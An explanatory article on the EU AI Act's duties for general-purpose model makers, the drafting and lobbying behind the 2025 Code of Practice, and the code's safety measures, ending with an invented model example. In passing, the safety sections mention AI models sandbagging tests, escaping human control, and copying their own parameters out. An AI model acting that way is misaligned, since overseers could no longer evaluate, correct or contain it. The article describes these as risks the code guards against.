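# How Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta responded to the EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

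## What the AI Act demands of model makers and what signing the code changes

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary guide to how companies that make large AI models can meet their duties under the AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence. Independent experts wrote the code, and the European Commission, the EU's executive arm, published it on 10 July 2025. Microsoft, Google and Amazon signed it. Meta, which develops the Llama models, refused. On its page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission lists 21 companies that signed the whole code, including OpenAI, Anthropic and France's Mistral AI. Elon Musk's xAI signed one of the code's three chapters.

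The code is voluntary, but the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), which entered into force on 1 August 2024, binds signatories and non-signatories alike. Meta therefore has the same duties as Google and risks the same percentage of its revenue if it breaks them. Signing changes how a company proves that it complies and how closely the regulator, the Commission's AI Office, is likely to question it.

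### Which companies and models the law covers

The duties fall on the "provider" of a model, meaning whoever develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. Under the Act's text, as marked up in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a provider can be based anywhere and need not charge for the model. A Californian company that lets Europeans download its model for free in the course of its business is a provider. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines for model makers also counts offering a model through a cloud service or building it into an app as placing it on the market.

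The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Large language models are the typical case. The definition has no measurable threshold, so in July 2025 the European Commission added a rule of thumb in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). A model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations and it can generate text, speech, or images or video from a text prompt. A floating-point operation is one step of computer arithmetic, such as a single multiplication. Training a model with one billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what it has learned, typically takes about 10^23 such operations, and a model of that size is small by current standards.

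The rule of thumb has exceptions. A system that used ten times as much computation but can only transcribe speech falls outside the definition. The guidelines do not bind companies, since only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission has announced that it will base its enforcement on them.

### Models with systemic risk

The Act adds a second tier of duties for the most capable models because of the systemic risks they may pose. It defines a systemic risk as a risk that is specific to these models and has a significant impact on the EU market, either because the model reaches many people or because it could harm public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must also be able to spread at scale through products that other companies build on the model.

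A model enters this tier if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Commission can also designate a model whose capabilities or impact it judges equivalent. Because capabilities are hard to compare, a model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" under *Article 51*, in the European Commission's consolidated text of the Act, once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations. That is a hundred times the rule-of-thumb threshold for counting as a general-purpose model.

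The guidelines contain two formulas that give a sense of this number. For many language models, the computation C is roughly

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters that a developer trains on 17 trillion tokens comes to about 1.02 × 10^25, just over the line. The other formula starts from the hardware: multiply the number of chips by the running time in seconds, by the peak speed of each chip, and by the share of that speed actually achieved. Nvidia's H100 chip has a peak of 989 trillion operations per second. At half that speed, 10,000 of these chips would cross the threshold in a little over three weeks.

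The count is cumulative and includes fine-tuning (further training after the main run) and the computation used to generate private synthetic data, even data the developer later discarded. It excludes safety tests and failed experiments. It also excludes the training of a larger "parent" model whose outputs are used to teach a smaller one, a technique called distillation, so a very capable distilled model can fall below the threshold. The Commission can designate such models individually. Providers may estimate the total by any method they judge accurate to within 30%.

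Once a model crosses the threshold, or the provider learns that it will, the provider's first obligation is to notify the European Commission within two weeks. Companies plan large training runs well in advance, so the Commission expects an estimate before the run begins, and the notice may be due before the model exists.

The provider may argue in its notice that the model is not among the most advanced. The provider bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. The Commission does not accept safeguards as a reason to exempt a model from the tier, though they count towards meeting the duties.

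The Commission does not regard "the most advanced models" as a fixed level of ability, and Article 51 requires it to amend the threshold when technical progress makes that necessary. The threshold was still 10^25 in the version of the Act dated 27 July 2026.

### What every provider must do, and what the largest models add

*Article 53*, in the European Commission's edition of the Act, contains the duties that apply to every provider of a general-purpose model:

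- keep technical documentation on the model, including how the company trained and tested it, and hand it to the AI Office or national authorities on request;
- give companies that build products on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes finding and respecting the notices by which rights holders reserve their works from text and data mining;
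- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content used for training, on a template from the AI Office.

A provider based outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it. Of the four duties in the list, only the training-data summary requires publication. The technical documentation goes to the authorities under confidentiality rules, and the copyright policy can stay inside the company. Outsiders checking a provider's compliance can therefore examine only the summary directly and must take much of the rest on trust.

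Article 55 of the AI Act sets additional duties for providers of models with systemic risk. According to the copy of the law in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, they must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. Providers must also assess and mitigate systemic risks that may arise from the model's development, release or use, report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, and protect the model and the machines it runs on against attack.

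Article 55 is short, and nearly everything in it depends on how one reads words such as "adequate" and "state of the art". The Commission's guidelines clarify some of this. For example, the Commission counts it as a serious incident if someone steals a model's parameters or if the model copies them out of the company's control. It also treats a model as the same model from the start of its main training run until the end of its use, so a company cannot assess the risks only once, at launch. Most of the remaining detail is in the code's chapter on safety and security.

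### Where the open-source exemption stops

Developers of free and open-source models do not have to prepare technical documentation for authorities, provide information to companies that build on the model, or appoint an EU representative. They must still have a copyright policy and a training-data summary because, according to the European Commission, publishing a model's parameters does not necessarily reveal much about the data used to train it or how the developer dealt with copyright. The exemption matters for Meta because it built its reputation in AI on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

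The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk. A provider that releases the parameters of a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has every duty in Articles 53 and 55, unless it persuades the Commission that the model does not pose systemic risk.

Many models that their makers call open also fail the licence test. The licence must let users obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model. It fails if it forbids commercial use or requires companies with more than a certain number of users to get a separate licence. Meta's Llama 4 licence sets that limit at 700 million monthly users. The Commission does accept proportionate restrictions for safety. A provider also loses the exemption if it charges for the model or offers it only on its own website with paid advertisements.

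### What a signature does

Articles 53 and 55 allow providers to "rely on codes of practice" to demonstrate that they comply. The Commission and the AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives, have confirmed that this code is adequate. Following it therefore gives a signatory a recognised way to show that it meets its duties, and the AI Office focuses on whether the signatory follows the code. The Commission promises signatories less administrative burden and more legal certainty than other companies. Signatories also sit on a Signatory Taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, which discusses how to apply the code consistently.

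Signing the code creates no new legal duties. In a client memo, the law firm Paul, Weiss cites the code's statement that it neither adds to nor extends providers' obligations. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on signing, there is no deadline for joining and a signatory may withdraw at any time. A company can also opt out of individual chapters, but it then loses the benefit of signing for those chapters. xAI, which signed only the safety and security chapter, must prove by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties.

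It is less clear how much legal certainty a signatory gets. The text of the Act supports something weaker than the "safe harbour" that Paul, Weiss raised as a possibility, in which a company that follows the code would be safe from prosecution. Only harmonised standards, which European standards bodies draw up at the Commission's request, give a company a "presumption of conformity", meaning that the authorities must start from the assumption that it complies. The code is a stopgap until such standards exist and carries no such presumption. A signatory can expect a sympathetic regulator, but the Commission, or ultimately the Court of Justice, could still find that it broke the Act.

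The Commission also promised that until August 2026 the AI Office would treat signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith. This promise had limited value because the Commission had no power to enforce the duties against anyone before then.

Signing also carries a risk. Paul, Weiss advised companies to weigh simpler compliance against the risk of publicly making commitments that may go beyond the text of the Act. The code states that it adds no obligations, but this does not fully remove the risk. The Commission can fine a company for infringing the Act, not for breaking the code as such. But a signatory that falls short of the code can no longer use it to prove compliance, and the Commission will be focused on whether it is following the code. If the code sets a stricter standard than a court would under Article 55, signatories will have accepted the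 stricter one.

### What a company must do if it does not sign

A provider that has not signed the code must show what the Act calls "alternative adequate means" of compliance, and the European Commission judges whether they are good enough. The company has to design its own measures, report them to the AI Office and explain how each one satisfies the law. The Commission suggests a gap analysis, which compares the company's measures with those in the code.

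The suggested gap analysis would compare a company's measures with the code even if the company had refused to sign it. The Act does not require this analysis, and a provider can still argue that a quite different approach meets Article 55. However, it would have to make that argument to officials who know the code well and have already declared it adequate.

Non-signatories may also face more requests for information and for access to their models for testing, at any point in a model's life. The Commission says this is because the AI Office will know less about how they work. That is plausible, and the extra requests also make refusing to sign more burdensome. Companies that refuse avoid the code's commitments but take on legal work and uncertainty about what the AI Office will accept.

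### The timetable

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has had the power to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Malta's data protection regulator, the IDPC, summarised this as enforcement after one year for new models and after two for existing ones (*European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025).

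A provider that keeps refining an older model can keep the 2027 deadline for it, because the Commission treats a model as the same model throughout its life. A new large training run produces a new model, and the duties apply to that model as soon as it reaches the market.

Model makers already had legal obligations during the year without enforcement. Companies that were training a model with systemic risk in August 2025, and meant to release it in the EU, had two weeks to notify the Commission. The AI Office also began what it calls technical compliance dialogues with providers. In *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the European Commission calls these talks its "first tool of choice" and plans to use its formal powers where the talks are not enough.

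In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through a regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI. *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, by the law firm Cooley, explains that the regulation postponed obligations for "high-risk" AI systems, a separate category that covers particular uses of AI rather than general-purpose models. It did not delay enforcement against model makers, and *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reported that the enforcement powers took effect on 2 August as planned.

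The amendments also gave the AI Office exclusive responsibility for AI systems built on a general-purpose model when the same provider develops both, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. A company that runs a chatbot on its own model will therefore generally answer to one supervisor for both.

### How large a fine can be

The Commission can demand documents, test a model, order a provider to reduce a risk, restrict a model's sale or have it withdrawn, and impose fines. *Article 101*, in the European Commission's edition of the Act, limits fines to 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. For companies with a turnover above 500 million euros, the 3% limit is always the higher one.

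Meta's revenue in 2025 was about $201 billion, so its maximum fine is about $6 billion. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had revenue of about $403 billion that year, so its maximum is about $12 billion. Both maximums assume that the Commission counts the whole group's revenue, and they will change with each year's accounts. Signing the code did not lower Google's maximum.

Signing the code can affect the size of a fine below that ceiling. Article 101 obliges the Commission to take commitments under a code of practice into account when it sets the amount. In its guidelines, the Commission says only that it "may" treat commitments a company has implemented as a mitigating factor, depending on the circumstances. Its FAQ on signing does not list lower fines among the benefits. The Act outranks the guidelines, so a signatory can insist that the Commission consider its commitments. But no text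 specifies how much lower the fine should be, and a company that signed the code and then ignored it would have little basis for seeking a reduction.

The Commission can fine a provider only for an intentional or negligent infringement, and it must hear the provider first. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. A company can also be fined for ignoring a request for information, giving a misleading answer or refusing access to its model, even if it has not breached Article 53 or 55. Non-signatories can expect more of these requests, so they have more reason to take care.

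## The drafting of the code and what the companies asked for, September 2024 to July 2025

The AI Act set a deadline of 2 May 2025 for the code and left most of its contents to its drafters. The AI Office chose 13 unpaid independent experts to write it. Most came from computer science or AI governance research, and two law professors wrote the copyright rules. Most of the 13 worked at institutions outside the EU, including Stanford, Oxford and Cambridge.

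Drafting began on 30 September 2024 with an online meeting of nearly 1,000 participants from AI companies, civil-society groups, universities and publishing. The experts chaired four working groups, one on transparency and copyright and three on models with systemic risk. After each draft, they collected written comments, held meetings and rewrote the text. Companies that make general-purpose models also had separate workshops with the chairs.

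The experts did not need a consensus, unlike the committees that write European technical standards, and they sometimes adopted rules that most participants opposed. But a code that no large company signed would have achieved little, so the companies could demand changes in return for signing. The experts had to promise to keep the details of the drafting confidential until July 2030. Outsiders can compare the drafts with what companies asked for but can rarely tell why a particular passage changed.

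### Three drafts and a missed deadline

The experts published the first draft on 14 November 2024. It was a 36-page outline with an initial list of systemic risks and measures to address them. It drew 354 written responses, according to the experts' introduction to the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. CCIA Europe, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, said in its statement *EU's GPAI Code* (2024) that participants had only ten days to comment.

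The second draft, published on 19 December 2024, was almost twice as long as the first. The experts turned general measures into firm commitments and added "key performance indicators" for checking whether a company had kept them. Wolters Kluwer's *Second and Third drafts of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice have been released* noted that the draft also contained new obligations for providers.

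The third draft came out on 11 March 2025. It had been due in the week of 17 February, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission finally publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The experts simplified the text and split it into sections on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. In *Copyright and the third draft of the EU GPAI Code*, the law firm Slaughter and May pointed out to companies with smaller models that only two of the draft's 18 commitments applied to every provider. The other 16 applied only to models with systemic risk.

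The European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2025), noted that the code still had no final text on 2 May. Kroet (2025) reported in the Euronews article *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* that the AI Office had told participants to expect it "ahead of August 2025", when the legal duties would begin. The Commission published the code on 10 July, ten weeks late. It now had three chapters with separate authors.

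### What the four companies asked for

Meta was the most hostile in public. On 4 February 2025 Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, told an audience in Brussels that the code was "unworkable and infeasible" and created unnecessary hurdles for Western open-source models, according to Agence Europe's *Meta says future European AI Code of Practice is “infeasible”* (2025). *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that monitors corporate lobbying, and its German counterpart, LobbyControl, quotes a confidential paper in which Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach".

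Accounts differ on whether Meta had already decided not to sign. Corporate Europe Observatory understood Kaplan to mean that Meta would refuse unless the text changed significantly. In *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (2025), Paul Nemitz, a former Commission official, and Amin Oueslati of the think tank The Future Society described his position as a plain refusal. If they are right, Meta decided five months before there was a final text.

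Google also criticised the draft in public. Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, told Politico that it was a "step in the wrong direction" at a critical time for Europe's competitiveness, according to DIGIT. Germany's public lobby register contains Google's detailed requests, because lobbyists there have to file the papers they send to ministries and members of parliament. Google's entry, *Erarbeitung von Sicherheitsstandards für KI-Modelle und Sicherstellung von internationaler Harmonisierung* (Lobbyregister, 2025), lists several papers sent on 17 February 2025, including a two-page *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice* for the finance ministry and a one-page German text, *AI Act Code of Practice*, for members of the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament.

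In the summary, Google objected to giving exact parameter counts and details of its training infrastructure and energy use, which it considered a security risk. It proposed broad bands instead. It also complained that reports every six months would keep essential staff from their work, and that the copyright rules might apply to companies' activities outside the EU.

Microsoft argued in more technical terms and often proposed replacement wording. It wrote to the economics ministry about the second draft on 10 February 2025 and about the third on 8 April, according to its register entry, Lobbyregister's *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2025). In the February paper, *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, Microsoft opposed a commitment to spend a fixed percentage of engineering hours on safety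 work, arguing that this would reward companies for keeping current methods rather than automating them.

By April Microsoft had moved on to the timing of reports. The third draft would have required a company to send the AI Office a forecast of a model's capabilities, possible risks and planned safeguards four weeks after notifying the office that the model would pose systemic risk. In *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, Microsoft pointed out that the model would often still be in training then, so the forecast would be incomplete and possibly misleading. It also asked the experts to drop the requirements that companies report "near-misses" and that in-house testing teams have formal qualifications, such as a PhD. Even so, Microsoft wrote that the code could become an "agile and practical method" of showing compliance.

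Evidence of what Amazon wanted is mostly indirect. Kroet listed Amazon among the companies at the provider workshops, and it belongs to CCIA Europe. Its cloud division's entry on the AI Act in the German lobby register, *Umsetzungsgesetze zum europäischen AI Act* (Lobbyregister, 2026), is about central supervision of the law rather than the contents of the code.

Meta, Google and Microsoft had the same main complaint, that the experts drafting the code were going beyond the AI Act. Two of the three later signed, so objecting to the drafts did not reliably predict who would refuse. The complaint is partly true, but it would apply to almost any useful code. Article 55 requires companies to evaluate models and reduce risks without specifying how, and any explanation of how adds detail that is not in the law. The complaint is stronger where lawmakers had considered and rejected a specific requirement,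 as CCIA Europe argued they had with outside evaluation.

### Outside evaluation of models

The Act requires companies to evaluate models with systemic risk but does not specify who must test them. Recital 114, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, allows internal or external testing. When the second draft came out, CCIA Europe objected that the experts had revived mandatory third-party assessment after lawmakers had rejected it. Google told German officials that third-party assessment could expose intellectual property and create bottlenecks.

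In February, Microsoft objected to the second draft's terms of access for outside evaluators, who could have asked for enough time, engineering support, a computing budget and "non-restrictive" access to a model. Microsoft wrote in *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft* that the existing practice was to admit selected testers under strict security and confidentiality rules. It wanted the code to recognise other methods too, such as bug bounties, in which a company pays outsiders who find flaws.

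The experts kept the principle of independent assessment. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, thought the third draft was much weaker overall than the first, but welcomed changes that made it harder for companies to excuse themselves from independent assessment. CCIA Europe still complained about "burdensome external risk assessments" when Euronews (2025) asked for its reaction.

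In April Microsoft asked again for outside assessment to be optional. It suggested that the code should encourage such assessment before release only if the model posed additional risks compared with existing ones, the company lacked the expertise to assess them, and it could find qualified assessors. A company of Microsoft's size would rarely have to admit that it lacked the expertise, so the proposal would have exempted the largest developers almost entirely.

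Microsoft's practical argument was better. Few outside experts could assess these risks, and there were no agreed standards for judging whether their tests were valid. But a company that tests its own models has a commercial interest in passing them, and the shortage of assessors will not end unless companies are required to hire them. The experts who drafted the code kept outside evaluation in the final version, with exceptions. On the day the code was published, CCIA Europe's *AI Act* (2025) still described the measure as "overly prescriptive and disproportionate".

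### The list of risks

The companies had more success with the list of risks. In the second draft, the experts separated systemic risks, which a company had to assess and reduce, from additional risks, which it should only consider. The mandatory list included nuclear risks, the loss of human oversight and "large-scale, illegal discrimination".

Google and Microsoft asked, in identical wording, for discrimination to become an optional item on the code's list of risks, according to Corporate Europe Observatory, which had seen papers they sent to EU governments. The group concluded that the two competitors had coordinated their positions. The request is not in the short papers they filed in Germany in February, but both companies also filed longer ones. In its short paper, Google asked more generally for the list to be limited to risks that a developer can reduce in the model itself.

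In the third draft, the experts moved discrimination to the optional list. Companies had to consider it only if it was reasonably foreseeable and specific to a model's most advanced capabilities. The experts' reasoning had a basis in the Act, which ties systemic risk to the capabilities of the most advanced models, while less advanced models can also be biased.

The Act also supported the critics. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, pointed to Recital 110, which acknowledges international approaches that treat harmful bias, discrimination and loss of privacy as risks of these models. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) objected that the experts had made privacy optional and omitted environmental harm. Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice worries former AI Act MEP negotiators* reported that seven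 members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act wrote to the Commission, alarmed that assessing risks to fundamental rights and democracy was "suddenly entirely voluntary".

In April, Microsoft asked the experts to cut the mandatory list further by removing "harmful manipulation". It argued that whether a model manipulates people depends largely on the product built around it, and that Article 5 of the Act already prohibits manipulative techniques. The experts kept harmful manipulation on the list in the final code.

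### Copyright checks on training data

Companies fought hardest over copyright. A non-profit employee who followed the talks told Corporate Europe Observatory that resistance to outside evaluation was "nothing compared to" the resistance on copyright. Two measures in the early drafts caused particular concern, which would have required companies to carry out "copyright due diligence" on datasets obtained from others and to ensure they had lawful access to protected works.

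Microsoft asked the experts to delete two copyright measures from the second draft because they would reverse the burden of proof, requiring a company to prove that it had complied rather than requiring others to prove that it had not. Google asked for a smaller change: that the code require only "reasonable efforts" on due diligence and respect for opt-outs.

That phrase appeared in the third draft less than a month later. A company would have to "make reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information" about third-party datasets, instead of carrying out due diligence. The ban on using a model in ways that infringe copyright also became a duty to make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of infringing output. The copyright section of the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes the changes as a simpler and clearer version of the same core elements.

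The experts appear to have moved a long way towards what the industry wanted, but the match with Google's request does not prove that Google caused the change. "Reasonable efforts" is a stock phrase in contracts, the paper went to a German ministry rather than to the experts, and hundreds of others had commented on the same draft.

Authors wanted the opposite. Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers' Council complained to Corporate Europe Observatory that companies had used writers' works without asking and that writers now had to prove it. That is hard to do without a list of the works in the training data, and the code did not require one.

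In the final copyright chapter, the experts dropped the check on third-party datasets but were stricter about websites that persistently infringe copyright. According to the law firm William Fry, as reported in Digital Watch's *GPAI Code of Practice creates legal uncertainty for non-signatories*, an earlier draft had required only reasonable efforts to avoid such sites, while the final text required companies to exclude them. CCIA Europe said the copyright section had "worsened" and objected to new rules on handling complaints and on search engines.

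### The dispute over access to the drafters

On 30 April 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl accused the Commission of giving large technology companies "structural advantages". Their main evidence was the provider workshops. Fifteen US companies, nearly half of those on the reported invitation list, could talk to the chairs there, while some 350 other organisations mostly took part in crowded online meetings. They had to submit questions to those meetings in advance through a polling tool and could not unmute themselves. The groups' sources added that nobody sent them the minutes of the provider workshops, and that civil society got its own workshop only after the third draft.

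Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, denied any structural favouritism and told Kroet that everyone involved could contribute on equal terms and by the same routes. This is hard to reconcile with workshops that only model makers could attend. The Act gave the Commission a better defence, since it provides for model makers to participate in drawing up codes and for civil society to "support the process". Model makers are also the only ones who can sign the code, and they know the most about how the technology works. Google had complained to the Commission in January that other participants heavily outnumbered developers.

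The campaign groups also objected to the consultants who helped the AI Office run the process. One of them, Wavestone, had won a Microsoft partner award, and another was the Centre for European Policy Studies, whose corporate members included Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon's cloud division. *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reported in June that the groups were taking the matter to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The consultants organised meetings and, according to the groups' sources, summarised written comments for the drafting. This gave the consultants some potential influence over the text, but the groups did not show that they had used it.

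At the end of June, Nemitz and Oueslati made the more serious allegation that the Commission had shown the latest version of the code only to a few leading US companies. They offered no documents to support this. They also argued that the Commission had weakened its own position by treating big companies' signatures as the measure of success, because companies could then demand concessions in return for signing.

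### Pressure from Washington and the call for delay

The US government was opposing EU technology rules at the same time. At an AI summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that regulation could "kill" the technology, and that month the Trump administration threatened tariffs against governments that taxed or fined American technology companies. In *Silicon Valley and Washington push back against Europe*, Nover connected Vance's speech with the criticism from Meta and Google earlier that month. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, promised at the summit that the code would not create "any extra burden".

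In April the US Mission to the EU wrote to the Commission to object to the code, and a Commission spokesperson confirmed that the letter had arrived. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, Bloomberg reported that the Mission called the code too burdensome and pushed for a pause in implementing the AI Act. The experts had already made their largest concessions on discrimination and copyright by then, so the letter could not have caused those, although the earlier threats may have contributed.

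In early July a group of European companies also asked the Commission to "stop the clock" on the AI Act for two years. Kaplan said there were 44, including Bosch, Siemens, SAP, Airbus and BNP, in a post that TipRanks reproduced. France's Mistral AI also asked for a delay, according to The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty*. A delay, which the Commission refused, would have helped the companies more than a softer code because it would have postponed the legal duties themselves.

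The industry was divided over the final code, which came out on 10 July. The Business Software Alliance, another trade association, welcomed changes that made the text more flexible and workable but still had some reservations (BSA, 2025). CCIA Europe called the burden disproportionate and asked for more time, partly because the Commission had not yet published its guidelines on which companies and models the rules covered. The guidelines appeared eight days after the code, about two weeks before the duties took effect.

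## What the final code asks of a company that signs

The final code has 40 measures, by EPRS's count. Eight of them, three on transparency and five on copyright, apply to makers of any general-purpose model. The other 32 are in the Safety and Security chapter and apply only to makers of models with systemic risk. In a statement accompanying the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the drafting chairs wrote that they had assumed about 5 to 15 companies would be subject to it. They warned that hundreds of models might pass the 10^25 threshold within a few years, and urged the Commission to keep the duties aimed at the most advanced ones.

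### Writing a safety framework

A company with a systemic-risk model first needs a safety framework, a written policy on how it tests for dangerous capabilities and what it does when it finds them. Among other things, the framework has to cover:

- the points during development at which the company will run quick tests, for instance after a certain amount of computation;
- the levels of capability at which the company would treat a model as riskier, and the safeguards it would need at each level;
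- an estimate of when the company expects to build a model that reaches a level none of its models has reached so far;
- whether governments or other outsiders have any influence on its decisions to go ahead with a model;
- who in the company is responsible for managing the risks.

The company must review the framework at least once a year, and sooner if it has reason to think the framework no longer works. The review also covers whether the company has followed its own rules, including any lapses and the reasons for them. Each new version needs a changelog that explains what changed and why.

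### Identifying and analysing the risks

Every signatory with a systemic-risk model must assess four risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, such as making it much easier for someone to build a weapon;
- loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model;
- cyber offence, meaning large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks that the model makes possible;
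- harmful manipulation, meaning the use of persuasion or deception to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

A company cannot leave out any of the four risks on the grounds that its model is harmless in that respect. It must also look for other systemic risks, where it has more discretion. In listing them, it must draw on examples that include discrimination, privacy, the environment and democratic processes. This partly addresses the complaint by members of the European Parliament that assessing such risks was now voluntary. But the company itself decides whether its model poses any of these other systemic risks, and if it concludes that there are none, it need not analyse them further. It must still describe to the AI Office how it reached its list.

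For each risk on the list, the company develops scenarios for how the harm could happen, gathers outside information such as research and records of past incidents, and tests the model. It then estimates how likely and severe the harm would be. The estimate can be a probability or a word such as "moderate".

The rules on testing are more exacting. Testers must try to bring out everything the model can do, with at least the skill and resources of the people likely to misuse it. If criminals could plausibly retrain the model or connect it to other software, testers must do the same. They must also guard against "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately performs worse during a test. The drafters considered 20 business days enough for most evaluations. Microsoft had objected to formal qualifications for testers, and the final version lets them qualify in several ways, including with a PhD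 or three years of relevant work experience.

### Deciding whether the risks are acceptable

The company may develop, release or use a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable under criteria it sets itself. For the four mandatory risks, it must define measurable risk levels based on the model's capabilities, including at least one level that the model has not reached. It must also leave a safety margin in case its tests have missed something or its safeguards fail. If the risks are too high, the company must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, improve its safeguards and repeat the assessment.

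The code leaves each company to decide how much risk is acceptable, so two companies with identical test results could make opposite decisions about a release and both be following the code. The main check is that each company must justify its decision in detail to the AI Office. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, noted a few months before the code came out that there was no consensus on how to determine an acceptable level of risk, so the drafters had no agreed standard to adopt.

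### Safeguards and security

The company can choose its safeguards, such as removing dangerous material from the training data, training the model to refuse certain requests, monitoring how people use it, or giving vetted users access first. The safeguards must withstand deliberate attempts to get around them, given how the company distributes the model. This is harder for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads the parameters can retrain the model to stop refusing, and the developer cannot monitor how people use it on their own computers.

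The European Commission's text requires security measures to prevent theft of the model and sets a minimum threat they must withstand. The company must be able to resist about ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to 1 million euros on the attack. It must also protect the model against insiders, including AI models that try to copy themselves out. The minimum excludes attacks by foreign governments, but a company must plan for any other attackers it expects.

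The listed security measures include strong encryption, background checks on staff who can access a model's parameters, and a register of every device that stores them. A company may replace these measures with others that achieve the same objectives. A model is exempt from the security rules if it is less capable than one that anybody can already download, and the rules stop applying once the company publishes the model's parameters.

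### Outside evaluators

The company must have independent evaluators test the model in addition to running its own tests. The evaluators must not depend on the company financially, operationally or through its management, and they need adequate access, information and time.

Under one of two exceptions, a company can do without outside evaluators if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. Broadly, this means that the model scores no higher than the reference on relevant benchmarks and that the company foresees no materially different way it could cause harm. The reference can be a model that was on the market before the code came out, even if nobody assessed it under the code, as long as there are no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. The exception will help with smaller or updated models, but a company's most capable new model should rarely qualify.

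The other exception applies to a company that searched early and still found no qualified evaluator, for example after a public call open for 20 business days. It must then treat the missing evaluation as an additional source of uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable. This partly meets Microsoft's objections but is much narrower than the exemption Microsoft had asked for.

After releasing a model, the company must also give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to it, including to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model counts as similarly safe or safer. The company may not retaliate against evaluators who follow basic rules of conduct, and it normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

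### Responsibility inside the company

The code also covers the company's internal organisation. In the arrangement the drafters recommend, a committee of the board oversees the management of systemic risk, and the executives who run research and products are responsible for the risks their work creates. Another executive, who does not run research or products, monitors how well they manage those risks. An internal auditor or someone in a similar role checks the whole arrangement. A company that organises itself this way can presume it has met the measure, but other structures are possible.

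Protection for whistleblowers is weaker. The company must promote a "healthy risk culture", but the code mentions a ban on retaliating against staff who go to the authorities only as an example of such a culture. The chairs thought existing law left a gap here and recommended that the AI Office set up its own reporting channel for whistleblowers.

### Reporting serious incidents

If a model is involved in a serious incident, directly or indirectly, the company must send the AI Office a first report within a fixed number of days:

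| What happened | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's parameters | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

The deadline runs from the day the company learns that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion is enough to trigger the duty to report. The company must update its report at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, then submit a final report within 60 days. It may also have to send the reports to national authorities. A company does not admit wrongdoing by reporting an incident.

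Microsoft had wanted near misses removed from the reporting rules. The final code does not require a separate report on them, but a company must mention any that appear to be connected to an actual incident, and a near miss can require it to reassess the model.

### An invented model from training to release

Suppose a Californian company called Norwell is planning its first systemic-risk model, Alder. On 1 February 2027 it settles the plan for the training run and realises that Alder will use more than 10^25 operations. Under the AI Act it has two weeks to notify the Commission, and it does so on 15 February.

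Norwell then has four weeks to approve its safety framework. It approves it on 15 March and has five business days, until 22 March, to give the AI Office an unredacted copy. It does not have to send the early forecast of Alder's capabilities and risks that the third draft would have required.

During training, Norwell runs quick tests every time the amount of computation doubles, following the schedule it set in its framework. It does not have to send the results to the AI Office as they come in. In April it advertises for outside evaluators and finds two qualified groups.

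Training ends in June, and the full assessment begins. Norwell's testers and the outside groups both find that Alder is better at breaking into computer systems than the framework allows without additional safeguards, so Norwell cannot release it yet. Norwell trains Alder to refuse more requests, adds monitoring and repeats the assessment. In August its executives decide that the remaining risk is acceptable.

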